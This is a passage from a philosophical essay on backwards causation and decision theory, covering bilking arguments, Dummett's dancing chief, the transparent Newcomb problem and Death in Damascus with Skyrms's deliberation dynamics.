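The other half of Black's dilemma depends on the idea that if Anna always fails, the call must be causing her failures. Ismael (2003), in *Closed Causal Loops and the Bilking Argument*, rejects this with an example from the philosopher John Earman that involves no people. A rocket can fire a probe that travels into the past. The rocket will fire the probe unless a safety switch is on, and the switch turns on if and only if a sensor detects the returning probe. If everything works, the rocket fires the probe if and only if it doesn't.

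This is not a contradiction, because the firing only *causes* the chain of events that would prevent it, and causal chains can break. Logically, something must go wrong in every attempt. A bug stops the program, the probe goes off course, or the switch jams. Each failure can have its own ordinary cause.

Paul Horwich, who wrote about time travel in the 1980s, thought that an endless run of such accidents would be an incredible coincidence. Ismael replies that the description of the attempts already guarantees that they fail. She compares them to the occasions when she fails to reach her mother by phone. Those calls fail for many different reasons, but it is no coincidence that they all fail.

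Ismael then makes the case harder by adding a hazard button that disables the safety switch while held down. When the button is down, the loop is open and launches usually go as planned, but when it is up, something always malfunctions. The technicians press it or not as they please, and it has no causal connection with any of the malfunctions, so the correlation looks inexplicable. Her explanation is that with the loop closed, the probe can be on its way only if something is going to break before the switch can stop it. The launch is therefore a sign of a coming malfunction, just as any effect is a sign of the conditions it required. The only unusual thing is that one of those conditions lies in the future.

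If she is right, Anna could fail a hundred times without the call affecting the penny. Anna might sneeze, the cat might jump on the table, or she might mishear "heads" as "tails", and each accident would have its own causes.

Huw Price sided with Horwich in 1996, but in *Lewis and the Price of Time Travel* (Price 2026) he accepts that Ismael was right and that his earlier argument begged the question. The accidents are improbable by the standards of a world without causal loops, but the two sides disagree about whether our world is like that. He still thinks a consistent theory can be a poor choice. Galileo argued against Aristotle's view that heavier bodies fall faster by imagining a light stone tied to a heavy one. On Aristotle's view, the light stone should slow the heavy one, yet the pair should fall faster because it is heavier than either. An Aristotelian could answer that some accident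 will spoil the experiment whenever anyone tries it. Calling the accidents unlikely wouldn't refute this answer, but Galileo's physics doesn't need them.

Price's comparison suggests how to treat Anna's hundred failures. Most people would look for a magnet under the table, or some other way for Houdini to control the penny, before they accepted a hundred unrelated accidents. That would be reasonable, but preferring the simpler explanation does not amount to the proof Black wanted.

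In *Bilking the bilking argument*, Roache (2009) objects to the preference for forwards causation itself. She imagines a world divided by a wall, with causes running in opposite directions on either side. Light passes through the wall both ways, so golfers on one side and cricketers on the other can watch each other's games, which they see running in reverse. Each group includes a sceptic who thinks that causes on the far side really run in the same direction as on their own. When part of the wall collapses, each sceptic crosses over to prove this by bilking.

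Roache argues that neither sceptic can succeed. Causation on each side is forwards by that side's standards, and no independent direction of time makes one side right. So if one sceptic could bilk, the other could too. But according to the bilking argument, each would then have shown that the other side's causation only appears to run backwards, and they can't both be correct. Attributing the sceptics' failures to earlier events doesn't help, because what is earlier for the golfer is later for the cricketer, so one set of failures would still involve backwards causation.

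She also explains why the failures wouldn't seem mysterious for long. The cricketers would see the visiting golfer walk backwards onto the pitch looking frustrated, try in reverse to stop the bowler, and run backwards to his own side. By their clock, his attempt always comes just before the ball moves, because seeing the ball move made him try. After watching this, the cricketers' own sceptic should understand what happened to him on the golf course.

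The weak step is the claim that the two sceptics can't both succeed. If a successful bilk shows only that one particular event lacked one particular cause, each sceptic could succeed occasionally without refuting anybody. Roache is entitled to assume otherwise against opponents who think that one success settles the matter, but not against the more careful version. Her example also differs greatly from Houdini's theatre, where every other process runs in the same direction. The example does show that forwards causation is the natural explanation of Anna's failures only because the rest of her world already runs forwards.

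### Dancing for a hunt that is over

Black's test requires Anna to find out what Houdini said before she decides what to do with the penny. In *Bringing About the Past*, Dummett (1964) asked what would happen if she could not find out beforehand.

He began by distinguishing a prayer to change the past from a prayer for God to have acted in the past. A father hears on the radio that a ship went down two hours ago with few survivors, and he prays that his son is not among the drowned. The father is asking God to have saved the boy at the time, not to change what happened, just as someone who prays before a voyage asks God to protect the ship later.

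One objection to the father's prayer is that it is pointless, because his son has already either drowned or survived. Dummett noticed that people in London had used the same argument during the bombing: either a bomb will kill you tonight or it won't, so taking shelter is either useless or unnecessary. The mistake is to infer from "you will survive" that taking shelter makes no difference, since you may survive only because you take shelter. If this answers the fatalist, the father can give a similar answer.

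Dummett then described a tribe that sends its young men on a lion hunt to prove their courage. They travel for two days, hunt for two and take two to return, accompanied by observers who report to the chief. The chief dances for all six days to make the young men brave. We tell him that the last two days of dancing are useless because the hunt is over. He replies that experience counts against this. An earlier chief danced for only four days, with disastrous results. Twice he himself fell ill and stopped dancing after four days, and both times the men turned out to have been cowards.

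So we challenge him to dance after the observers have come back and reported that the young men were cowardly. This reverses Black's test, in which Anna prevents the supposed cause after the effect has occurred, because the chief is to produce the supposed cause after the effect has failed to occur. If he dances, his dancing did not ensure the young men's bravery. If he inexplicably cannot move his legs, then dancing is not something he can do at will, and he should say that he *tries* to dance in order to find out whether they were brave.

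Dummett thought that these were not the only possible results. The chief never needed a perfect correlation, so he can accept an occasional failure. Sometimes he may be unable to dance for an unrelated reason, such as a snakebite or news that a neighbouring tribe is about to attack. And sometimes he may dance and later discover that somebody had bribed the observers and the young men had been brave after all. If he is rarely unable to dance, and rarely dances when the men were not brave, but often finds that the reports were false, he can go on believing both that dancing goes with bravery and that he can dance when he chooses.

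But he has to give up being able to find out how the hunt went before he decides whether to dance. Suppose the men are brave on 80% of the occasions when he dances through the last two days and on 20% of those when he doesn't. If the observers are right 99% of the time, then after a report of cowardice the chance that the men were brave is about 4% if he dances and 0.3% if he doesn't, so there is little point in dancing. If the observers are right only 60% of the time, the chances are 73% and 14%, so he has good reason to dance after bad news.

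Dummett concluded that nobody can hold on to all three of these beliefs if someone keeps testing them:

1. Doing A makes it more likely that E has already happened.
2. I can do A or not, as I choose.
3. I can find out whether E happened independently of whether I intend to do A.

We don't hold all three about the future either. I can't know whether I will be late for the train independently of whether I intend to run for it, so it makes sense to run in order to catch it. We take the third belief for granted about past events, and Dummett thought this is why affecting the past seems absurd. Someone who gave up that belief in a particular case could sensibly do A in order that E should have happened. Dummett found this attitude "paradoxical and unnatural", but he knew of no argument that would force the person to abandon it.

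Critics have often taken Dummett to mean only that the agent must be ignorant of the past event. Hasan (2018), in *Defending Backwards Causation against the Objection from the Ignorance Condition*, argues that this misreads him, and the text supports her. Dummett considered a chief who says his dance works only when he hasn't yet heard the news, but set that answer aside because it would make the chief's idea of causation too unlike ours. His condition concerns what anyone could find out independently of the chief's intention, so the chief can't meet it just by avoiding the news. Garrett (2016), in *Dummett on Bringing About the Past*, would drop the condition altogether, and thinks we can make sense of intentionally bringing about the past without limiting what the agent knows. Ben-Yami (2007), in *The impossibility of backwards causation*, concludes instead that the conditions under which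 Dummett's chief is reasonable are evidence that no agent can cause a past event.

The condition is at least easy to apply to Houdini. If he says "heads" aloud, Anna can learn what he said whatever she intends to do, so she must give up one of the other two beliefs. If instead he writes it down and locks it in a box that nobody can open until after the toss, she has no known prediction to defy. She might even put the penny down heads up to bring it about that he wrote "heads", as the chief dances to bring it about that the men were brave. Price thinks something like this could happen in physics. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, a measurement influences the earlier state of the particle it measures. But quantum mechanics prevents anyone from observing the affected properties beforehand, so nobody can learn the effect in time to interfere with the cause.

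### From tosses to choices

Black's example had to exclude a common cause, because otherwise nobody would have been tempted to say that the toss caused the call. But when the earlier event is an ordinary prediction and the later one is a choice, the two usually have a common cause. Anna's habits lead her to take the umbrella, and they also lead her brother to forecast that she will. His forecast and her choice can match on 99 mornings out of 100 although neither causes the other. A prediction requires backwards causation only if the predictor somehow receives information from the future choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a fortune teller who does this from one who works from someone's past behaviour or present state of mind.

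So if Anna hears the forecast and does the opposite, she has shown that her brother's forecasts are unreliable when she hears them and wants to defy them. She hasn't refuted any claim about the direction of causation. In Dummett's terms, she can choose either act and can learn the forecast whatever she intends, so she has to give up the belief that her choice will match it.

A predictor's overall record may barely show that he fails when people hear his forecasts and defy them. Suppose he makes 1,000 forecasts that nobody hears and gets 990 right, then announces 10 more to people who defy every one. He is still right 98% of the time overall, but he is always wrong about people who hear his forecast and want to defy it, so the 98% figure does not apply to them.

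The other half of Black's dilemma also loses its force. If Anna hears her brother's forecasts and always does what he predicted, we may well suspect that the forecasts influence her. That influence would be ordinary, since people often do what others expect of them.

A choice can therefore be evidence of an earlier prediction without causing it, but it is less clear whether the choice can be evidence for the person making it. In *The practical arrow*, Price quotes Ramsey's view that a present choice can be "a sign of the past" to someone else, but is irrelevant to the past for the person choosing. Price's example is a woman whose choice of a particular doughnut shows that she grew up in Berlin. An admirer who hopes she is a Berliner can sensibly hope that she picks it, but she can't sensibly pick it in order to have grown up there. She also knows where she grew up, whereas Dummett's chief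 doesn't know how the hunt went and treats his own decision to dance as good evidence that the young men were brave.

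## Newcomb's problem with the box open: bilking the predictor

As long as one box is closed, Anna doesn't know which forecast the predictor made, so she can't set out to falsify it. Now suppose both boxes are transparent. Before she chooses, she sees $1,000 in the small box and either $1,000,000 or nothing in the large one. Philosophers call this the transparent Newcomb problem, and *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses it to illustrate how an agent should take account of what she has observed. Anna has nothing against this predictor and only wants money, but she could now defy it as she defied her brother.

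### Four policies

Anna can decide in advance what to do if the large box is full and what to do if it is empty, which gives her four policies. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* calls them one-boxer, two-boxer, conformist and rebel. Suppose the predictor fills the large box if and only if it predicts that she will end up taking that box alone.

| Policy | If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Contents that make the prediction correct |
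|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | takes one: $1,000,000 | takes one: $0 | full only |
| Two-boxer | takes both: $1,001,000 | takes both: $1,000 | empty only |
| Conformist | takes one: $1,000,000 | takes both: $1,000 | either |
| Rebel | takes both: $1,001,000 | takes one: $0 | neither |

A one-boxer who finds the large box empty takes only that box anyway, so a predictor that left it empty was wrong about her. A conformist does whatever the contents show the predictor expected, which makes either forecast correct, while a rebel does the opposite and makes either forecast wrong. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an entry on the online reference site Arbital, points out that no predictor could fill the box if and only if the agent will one-box for every possible agent.

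Writers therefore usually choose a different rule. The predictor fills the large box if and only if it predicts that Anna would take that box alone *if she saw it full*. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) explains that the prediction then depends only on what she would do if she saw both boxes full. A predictor can be right about this even if she is a rebel. It predicts that she would take both, so it leaves the large box empty, and she takes only the empty box. This doesn't falsify the prediction, which was about what she would do if the box were full. With a correct predictor, one-boxers and conformists get $1,000,000, two-boxers get $1,000 and rebels get $0.

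Anna can still prove the predictor wrong under this rule if she sees a full box and takes both. An infallible predictor would never show a full box to someone who would do that. Arbital therefore stipulates that the predictor could be wrong, since otherwise Anna would be considering an act she could see was impossible.

### The bilking objection

The case for taking one box in the original problem assumes that the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. The bilking objection is that an agent who learns the forecast can falsify it, as Anna did when she heard Houdini's call and stopped the penny from landing heads. So the predictor can't be that reliable about every agent who sees its forecast, and an agent who has seen it can't simply assume that her choice will match it.

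Under the simpler rule the predictor is always wrong about rebels, but it can still have a good overall record if they are rare. They should be rare among people who want money, because a rebel who finds the large box empty leaves $1,000 behind and gets nothing. But the objection requires only that Anna *could* be a rebel.

Cavalcanti (2009) argues in reply, in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, that a Newcomb problem can exist only if the prediction is unavailable to the person choosing, even if others know it. Otherwise she could falsify it, as even the box with the red and green lights can.

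Cavalcanti's condition seems too strong for the rule about what Anna would do on seeing a full box. If she sees the million and leaves the $1,000, she has learned the forecast, and it is still correct. But he is right that a predictor can't be accurate *whatever* she decides to do with the information.

Cavalcanti thinks that quantum physics could provide a case where the information is hidden even in principle. On some interpretations, properties that nobody can observe help determine the results of measurements on entangled particles. If an experimenter could know these properties, she could use them to send signals faster than light, which could lead to inconsistent loops like the one with the rocket and its probe. Someone betting on the measurements could therefore face a Newcomb problem with no way to open the box.

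### The friend who can see inside

Someone else could still see the forecast when it is hidden from Anna. In 1974, George Schlesinger discussed the two-boxers' friend, who can see into the closed box and would always advise taking both. Cavalcanti replies that Anna learns nothing from advice that never varies. If the friend instead told her what was in the box, she would know the forecast and would no longer face the original problem.

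Two-boxers can accept this, since their argument never depended on Anna's hearing the advice. Gallow (2021), in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, uses an onlooker in the same way. Suppose two closed boxes each contain $100 if a reliable predictor expected Anna to take the left one, and $10 if it expected her to take the right one. The left box costs $80 and the right one is free. Evidential decision theory recommends paying for the left box, because taking it is strong evidence that both contain $100. An onlooker who can see $100 in each box sees her pay $80 when she could have had the same amount for free.

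One-boxers can answer that people who pay usually leave with $20 and people who don't usually leave with $10. This is the old dispute about whether to compare how Anna did with how other people did or with how she could have done. The onlooker makes the two-boxer's side more vivid but gives one-boxers no new reason to change their minds.

### Choosing the players

Another reply lets everyone know the forecast but restricts who can play. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, consider games in which all the players know the outcome in advance and still bring it about. In one example, Peter can end the game at once, leaving both players with 0, or trust Mary. If he trusts her, she can cooperate, which gives them 1 each, or exploit him, which gives her 2 and him −1.

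On the standard analysis, Peter ends the game because Mary would exploit him if he trusted her. Suppose instead that both know how the game will turn out. The outcome can't be that Peter trusts Mary and she exploits him, because he would know this and end the game first. The players also assume that if Mary were going to act differently, Peter would have foreseen it and acted differently himself. She therefore cooperates, and each gets 1. Fourny and his co-authors prove that exactly one such outcome exists in every finite game where the players can see all earlier moves and are never indifferent between two outcomes. Such an outcome is a fixed point because the players bring it about by responding to their knowledge of it.

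On her turn, Mary is in much the same position as Anna in front of a full box. Peter has already trusted her, and she could take 2 instead of 1. The forecast remains correct only because she doesn't treat his move as settled. So a public forecast is consistent with one conception of rationality, but someone who thinks Mary should take the 2 will reject that conception.

The predictor could also choose who plays. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, observe that an accurate predictor can't share its forecast with an agent who does the opposite of whatever she is told she will do, so the situation never arises. Suppose 100 people apply to play, and the predictor recognises the 10 who are rebels of this kind and turns them away. It may then be right about all 90 players. If it invites Anna, she has some evidence that she isn't a rebel. But she can still take both boxes when she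 sees a full one. If she does, the predictor was wrong to invite her.

### Steering by forecast

A predictor could instead accept everyone and announce only forecasts that will prove true. Under the simpler rule, this means showing one-boxers a full box, two-boxers an empty one, and rebels neither. Either forecast will be correct for a conformist, so the predictor can choose which to make, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that this lets it control what she does. If it wants to save money, it leaves the large box empty, and she takes both boxes and gets $1,000. If it is generous, it fills the large box, and she takes only that one.

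The predictor's control depends on how Anna responds, and she can choose her responses. If she takes one box whatever she sees, the only forecast that can prove true is that she will take one, so even a hostile predictor has to give her the million if it follows its own rule. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an agent should set up her responses to her own advantage. If the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, Anna will occasionally take an empty box and leave $1,000 behind, but she still averages $990,000 if it predicts 99% of one-boxers correctly.

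### With the million in view

Suppose Anna sees the million and has made no plans. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the predictor has already filled the large one and taking the small one adds $1,000.

Evidential decision theory also recommends taking both boxes here, although it recommends taking one when the large box is closed, because taking only the closed box is evidence that it contains the million. But once Anna can see the million, the probability that it is there is 1 whichever act she performs, so taking one box is worth 1,000,000 and taking both is worth 1,001,000. If she sees an empty box, the values are 0 and 1,000. Followers of either theory therefore take both boxes whatever they see. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) concludes that a competent predictor won't fill the box for them, so they will see an empty box and leave with $1,000.

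Functional decision theory recommends taking only the full box. On this theory, an agent should ask which output of her decision procedure would have the best results. The predictor forecast her choice by modelling that procedure, so its forecast depends on the output too. Suppose it is right 99% of the time about what Anna would do on seeing a full box, and that she takes both boxes if the large one is empty. If her procedure's output on seeing a full box is

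- one box, the expected payoff is 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010
- both boxes, it is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

With these payoffs, one-boxing is ahead whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds about 50.03%.

The calculation requires Anna to suppose something odd. She is looking at the million, but when she considers taking both boxes, she imagines that she would probably be looking at an empty box. A causal theorist will object that the box is full and would stay full. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* compares her to a traveller whom a driver rescues from the desert only because he expects payment when they reach town. Paying in town does the traveller no further good, but someone who wouldn't pay would probably still be in the desert. Functional decision theory recommends paying, and causal decision theory doesn't.

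Updateless decision theory, another policy-based theory, recommends doing whatever would have seemed wisest before the agent observed anything. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card, she loses nothing by showing it. But if that is her policy, Bob will know that any card she hides is high, so she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents per game on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says 0.5 and she loses 25 cents each time. The theory therefore tells her to hide a low card even after she has seen it. Demski and Garrabrant warn that this works only if the agent could have foreseen every situation it might face, which real agents can't do.

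An evidential theorist might hope to get the million by committing herself to one box in advance, but *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* notes that she would need to understand the whole situation and have a chance to commit before she saw the contents. A causal theorist could also see the value of committing before the prediction, since this would influence the prediction. Neither can get this benefit by committing after she sees the contents.

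The two sides therefore disagree about whether Anna should evaluate a policy or the act she is about to perform. The bilking objection doesn't settle this, because none of these theories recommends bilking the predictor to someone who only wants money. A two-boxer has a stable forecast, and so does someone who takes one box when she sees the million. The objection refutes only the view that the predictor would be right about an agent whatever policy she followed.

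### Satan's tip

When Anna sees a full box, she can infer which choice the predictor forecast. In other cases, an agent has information from the future about what her choice will lead to. Price (2011) argues in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* that causal decision theory can't deal with such information properly.

In Price's main example, God offers Anna a free bet on a fair coin. She gets $100 if she bets on heads and it lands heads, or $50 if she bets on tails and it lands tails. Satan, who has a crystal ball, then tells her that the coin is fair but lands tails about 99% of the time when she bets. If she goes by the chances, the expected value is $50 for heads and $25 for tails. If she goes by Satan's tip, it is $1 for heads and $49.50 for tails. Price thinks she should bet on tails.

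This creates a difficulty for Lewis, who defended causal decision theory and also held that our credences should normally match the known chances. He made an exception for people with crystal balls, who should follow what they have learned about the future. Price considers two versions of the game. If Anna *has* to bet, she can be 99% confident of tails, and the causal calculation favours tails. If she may also decline, she knows only that tails is 99% likely *given that she bets*. Lewis's formula excludes probabilities given an act, so Price thinks it must use the 50% chance and recommend heads.

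It is hard to believe that being allowed to decline a free bet should make Anna switch to heads. Lewis could recommend heads in both versions, but then he would be ignoring the crystal ball. If he recommended tails in both, Price says, he would be using evidence that his own theory excludes. Lewis set such cases aside as "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems", which Price says amounts to withdrawing from the debate.

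But the argument seems to assume that Anna has no credence about whether she will bet. If her credence that she will bet is b, her credence in tails is 0.99b + 0.5(1 − b). The causal calculation favours tails when this is above 2/3, which requires b to be above about 0.34. Since the bet is free, she should be nearly certain that she will take it. Causal decision theory can therefore recommend tails in both versions without using a probability given an act. Defenders of the strong thesis can't give this answer, and Price probably wouldn't accept it, since he agrees with them that deliberation crowds out prediction.

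Price also describes a version in which this answer doesn't help. God offers Anna a closed box that will contain $1,000,000 tomorrow if a fair coin lands tails tonight, and nothing if it lands heads. She may also take another $1,000. Satan tells her that the coin lands tails 99% of the time when people take only the closed box, and heads 99% of the time when they also take the $1,000. The payoffs and probabilities are the same as in Newcomb's problem. The causal calculation favours taking the $1,000, but Price would leave it.

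His own solution is to change what we mean by causation. Roughly, an outcome causally depends on an act if an expert advising the agent would treat the act as evidence for the outcome. Taking only the closed box then *does* cause the coin to land tails, and the causal and evidential theories agree. Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, develop this with an example of Dummett's, in which a man finds that his letters are never bills if he says "Click!" before opening them, and they add that saying it costs him tuppence. A causal theorist thinks he wastes the money, because the letter is already in the envelope. Price and Liu ask how she knows that saying "Click!" doesn't cause the earlier absence of a bill. If she relies on a rule, such as that causes come before their effects, she has to explain why a rational person should always respect it. If she defines causes by what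 it is rational to do, she can't use them to decide whether saying "Click!" is rational.

This is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to refute one-boxers by appealing to causation. Two-boxers may not need to give up their position, though, since they can say that the man wants the letter not to be a bill and that nothing he does now will change whether it is one. Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, think that neither side can compel the other. In their view, someone who misses out on money by following her own standards may look absurd to the other side without being irrational.

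### A ticket that will lose

Gallow argues that foreknowledge creates no *new* problem for causal decision theory. Gallow uses "foreknowledge" to mean information about future events that those events have caused, such as an oracle's report of what she has seen.

Suppose someone offers Anna a $50 ticket that pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, so she gains $100 on heads and loses $50 on tails. Before she decides, a reliable oracle tells her that the coin will land tails. If causal decision theory had to use the coin's 50% chances, buying would be worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = $25, and she should buy a ticket that she knows will lose.

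Gallow agrees that this would be terrible advice but blames a mistaken view of what would happen if Anna bought the ticket. Suppose she declines a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads. We would say she would have won if she had bet, although the chance of heads was only 50% when she declined. We hold the result fixed because her bet has no effect on the coin. Likewise, if the coin is going to land tails, it would still land tails if she bought the ticket. So buying is worth $100 if the coin lands heads and −$50 if it lands tails. Since she is sure it will land tails, buying is worth −$50 and she should decline, and this result doesn't require redefining causation.

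Foreknowledge makes other choices harder. In a letter, Lewis described a man who must fight a battle tomorrow and could spend his savings on armour. An oracle tells him that he will survive, but not whether he will have bought the armour. Lewis saw "excellent reasons both ways" (quoted in Bourne and Caddick Bourne). Gallow supposes that the man's chance of surviving is 90% with armour and 10% without, and that he values his life ten times as much as his savings. On the causal calculation, he should then buy the armour if his credence that he will buy it is above 1/5, and otherwise keep the money. Gallow thinks that a theory's advice shouldn't depend on how likely the man thinks he is to buy, but points out that the same dependence already arises with ordinary predictors, as in Death in Damascus.

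Gallow also warns against inferring that the man will survive whatever he does. If he buys the armour and survives, the armour probably saved his life. Dummett found the same mistake in the Londoners' argument against taking shelter.

### Where bilking returns

Anna can't bilk the oracle who told her about the coin, because buying the ticket or not has no effect on how the coin lands. Satan's tip is similar, since she can refuse to bet but can't make the coin land heads.

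Sometimes an agent could falsify the foreknowledge but doesn't know how. In one of Gallow's examples, Anna and her sister each have a wrapped present, one containing a toy and the other a lump of coal. Anna is about to put a sticker on one of them when the oracle tells her that the present with the sticker will turn out to contain the toy. Gallow thinks that wanting the toy gives her no reason to put the sticker on her own present, because the sticker can't change what is inside. She could prove the oracle wrong by putting it on the present with the coal, but she could only do this by luck while the presents are wrapped, because the wrapping, like Newcomb's closed box, hides what she would need to know. If she opens them first, she can do it whenever she likes.

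Bilking returns when the agent can infer something about her own choice. Gallow calls such decisions *wild*. Suppose Anna can have $1 or $100, and the oracle tells her that she will take the $1. Gallow says that she should take the $100. If the oracle is right, she will take the $1 and will have chosen irrationally. As she deliberates and becomes inclined towards the $100, she gets evidence that the oracle was wrong or that she has misremembered the message, so she shouldn't take her foreknowledge for granted. A causal theorist can likewise say that if Anna sees a full box, she should become more confident that the predictor made a mistake as she becomes inclined to take both boxes.

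The agent may also have foreknowledge of an effect of her choice. Suppose smoking causes cancer by blackening the lungs, almost nothing else blackens them, and the oracle tells someone considering smoking that her lungs will be black. The philosopher Reuben Stern thinks she may as well enjoy the cigarettes. Gallow replies that if she smokes and dies, the smoking killed her, and that she could have kept her lungs clean by not smoking. If she refrains, she has good evidence that the oracle was wrong.

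This answer isn't available if the source can't be wrong. Bourne and Caddick Bourne imagine a predictor that receives an accurate record from the future of how many boxes the player actually takes. If the large box contains a million, a player who tries to take both must fail. As with the rocket, something always goes wrong, perhaps an accident that leaves her able to grasp only one. They think a causal theorist could still reasonably try to take both, since even if she fails, she won't have chosen to give up the $1,000. She could also reasonably take only one, because succeeding in taking both would cause the large box to have been empty. If the large box were open and she could see the million, she would no longer have that reason to take only one. She would know that any attempt to take both would fail, but she would lose nothing by trying unless the accident itself harmed her.

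## Death in Damascus: deliberation that revises its own forecast

A predictor's forecast can disturb Anna's choice even if nobody shows it to her. She can estimate the forecast from what she expects herself to do, and each change in her expectation may change which option looks better. Gibbard and Harper gave the standard example in the 1978 article that introduced causal decision theory.

A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man rides to Aleppo that night, and the next day Death knocks on his door. Death had been surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew their meeting was to be in Aleppo. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, traces versions of the story back to the ninth century. Gibbard and Harper added an appointment book, which Death fills in weeks ahead using highly reliable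 predictions. A person dies if and only if the book names the city where he will be at the appointed time.

### Wherever she expects to go

Suppose Anna meets Death in Damascus. Surviving is worth 10 to her and dying is worth 0, and riding to Aleppo subtracts 1 whether she survives or dies. The book is right about 99% of the people who stay and 99% of those who ride.

| | Book names Damascus | Book names Aleppo |
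|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Ride to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Nothing she does now can change the book, so the causal calculation uses her plain credence, q, that it names Aleppo:

- staying: 10q
- riding: 9(1 − q) − q = 9 − 10q.

These are equal when q = 0.45. In Newcomb's problem two-boxing was ahead whatever q was, but neither city is better in both columns here, so Anna needs a value for q. She gets it from her act-credence. If p is her credence that she will ride, then

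q = 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.98p.

If she is evenly undecided, q is 0.5, which makes staying worth 5 and riding 4, so she should stay. But if she then becomes certain that she will stay, q falls to 0.01, which makes staying worth 0.1 and riding 8.9. If she instead becomes certain that she will ride, q rises to 0.99, which makes riding worth −0.9 and staying 9.9. In both cases q shifts because leaning towards a city is evidence that Death will be there. The two options are equally good only when q = 0.01 + 0.98p = 0.45, which gives p ≈ 0.449.

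Evidential decision theory does not have this problem. The probability that Death finds her is 0.99 given either act, so staying is worth 0.1 and riding is worth −0.9, whatever she expects to do. The theory recommends staying because it spares her the ride, though she will almost certainly die either way.

### Decisions that survive being made

Jeffrey proposed a test for such cases in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*. A decision is *ratifiable* if the chosen act still has the highest expected utility given the credences the agent would have once she had decided on it. Only two-boxing passes this test in Newcomb's problem, and Jeffrey hoped the test would let his evidential theory recommend two-boxing without mentioning causes. Joyce (2007) says in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* that Jeffrey later came to see the approach as problematic. Joyce finds Jeffrey's worries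 unconvincing, but argues that ratificationist arguments, if valid at all, presuppose causal decision theory.

In Damascus, neither of Anna's options is ratifiable. William Harper pointed out in 1986 that an agent in her position could do better by tossing a coin. Without the cost of the ride, tossing a fair coin is ratifiable if Death can't predict how it lands, because he is then equally likely to be in either city and she has no reason to prefer one. Armendt says this is perhaps a good idea, but warns against solving a decision problem by adding options to it. The coin also might not help, because Death might know when someone uses one and find that person wherever they go, as Paul Weirich imagined in 1985.

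### Skyrms's rule

Brian Skyrms took a different approach. Standard decision theory evaluates Anna's options once, using the credences she has at the time, while Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process that changes them. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes the process as a feedback loop. Anna's act-credences are evidence about the appointment book, what she believes about the book affects her expected utilities, and those are evidence of what she will do. One round goes as follows:

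1. Anna takes her current act-credences and works out q from them.
2. She calculates the causal expected utility of each option.
3. She averages these utilities, weighting each by her act-credence for that option. Skyrms calls the result the *status quo*.
4. She raises her credence that she will do something better than the status quo, lowers the others to match, and starts again.

Skyrms says that a rule like this "seeks the good". The agent stops deliberating when no option is better than the status quo. Her act-credences are then in equilibrium, so they are a stable forecast.

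There are many ways to decide how far the credences should move in the last step. One rule that Skyrms studied adapts a formula of the game theorist John Nash:

new p(A) = [k · p(A) + G(A)] / [k + ΣG].

G(A) is the amount by which option A beats the status quo, or zero if it doesn't. ΣG is the sum of these amounts over all options. The constant k measures caution, since a larger k makes each step smaller.

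Suppose Anna starts evenly undecided, with k = 10. Riding is worth 4 and staying 5, so the status quo is worth 4.5. Staying beats the status quo by 0.5, and riding doesn't beat it. Her new credence that she will ride is (10 × 0.5 + 0)/(10 + 0.5) = 0.476. This makes q about 0.477, so riding is now worth 4.23 and staying 4.77. Staying is still ahead, but by less, and the next step is smaller.

| Round | Credence in riding, k = 10 | Credence in riding, k = 1 |
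|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.464 | 0.735 |
| 3 | 0.458 | 0.144 |
| 4 | 0.454 | 0.860 |

The cautious Anna approaches 0.449. The hasty Anna faces the same problem and starts from the same place, but she overshoots in every round and ends up swinging between about 0.11 and 0.87. Armendt notes that an agent who adjusts her credences continuously will reach equilibrium in Death in Damascus without any swings. An agent who adjusts them in steps is sure to reach it only under further assumptions, for example that the steps shrink over time.

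The rule can also matter when an act-credence is zero or one. Models of biological evolution often multiply each type's share by its success relative to the average. If Anna revised her act-credences this way, an option with credence zero would stay at zero. If she started out certain of staying, she would never reconsider, even though riding would be worth 8.9. Such a rule doesn't seek the good when she starts from certainty, so a theorist who wants to use it has a reason to accept the weak thesis.

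In other problems the result depends on where the agent begins. Suppose the book belongs to a benefactor, who leaves a present worth 10 in the city where he expects Anna to be. Leaning towards a city is now evidence in favour of going there. The options are equal when q is 0.55 and p is about 0.551, but any small change in p leads her further from this point. If she starts at 0.6 and adjusts her credences cautiously, she becomes steadily more confident of riding and ends with an expected 8.9. If she starts at 0.5, she ends up staying, which is worth 9.9. Both forecasts are stable and both decisions are ratifiable. If a habit or passing mood made her start at 0.6, she ends up 1 worse off than if she had started at 0.5. The man in Lewis's letter, deciding whether to buy armour, is in the same position.

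### What to do at equilibrium

At 0.449 Anna has a stable forecast but no decision. Riding and staying are both worth 4.5, so the calculation gives her no reason to prefer either. Schwarz describes one natural response, on which decision theory should recommend a state of decision or indecision and need not recommend an act. Causal theorists who use Skyrms's model disagree about what this state is for.

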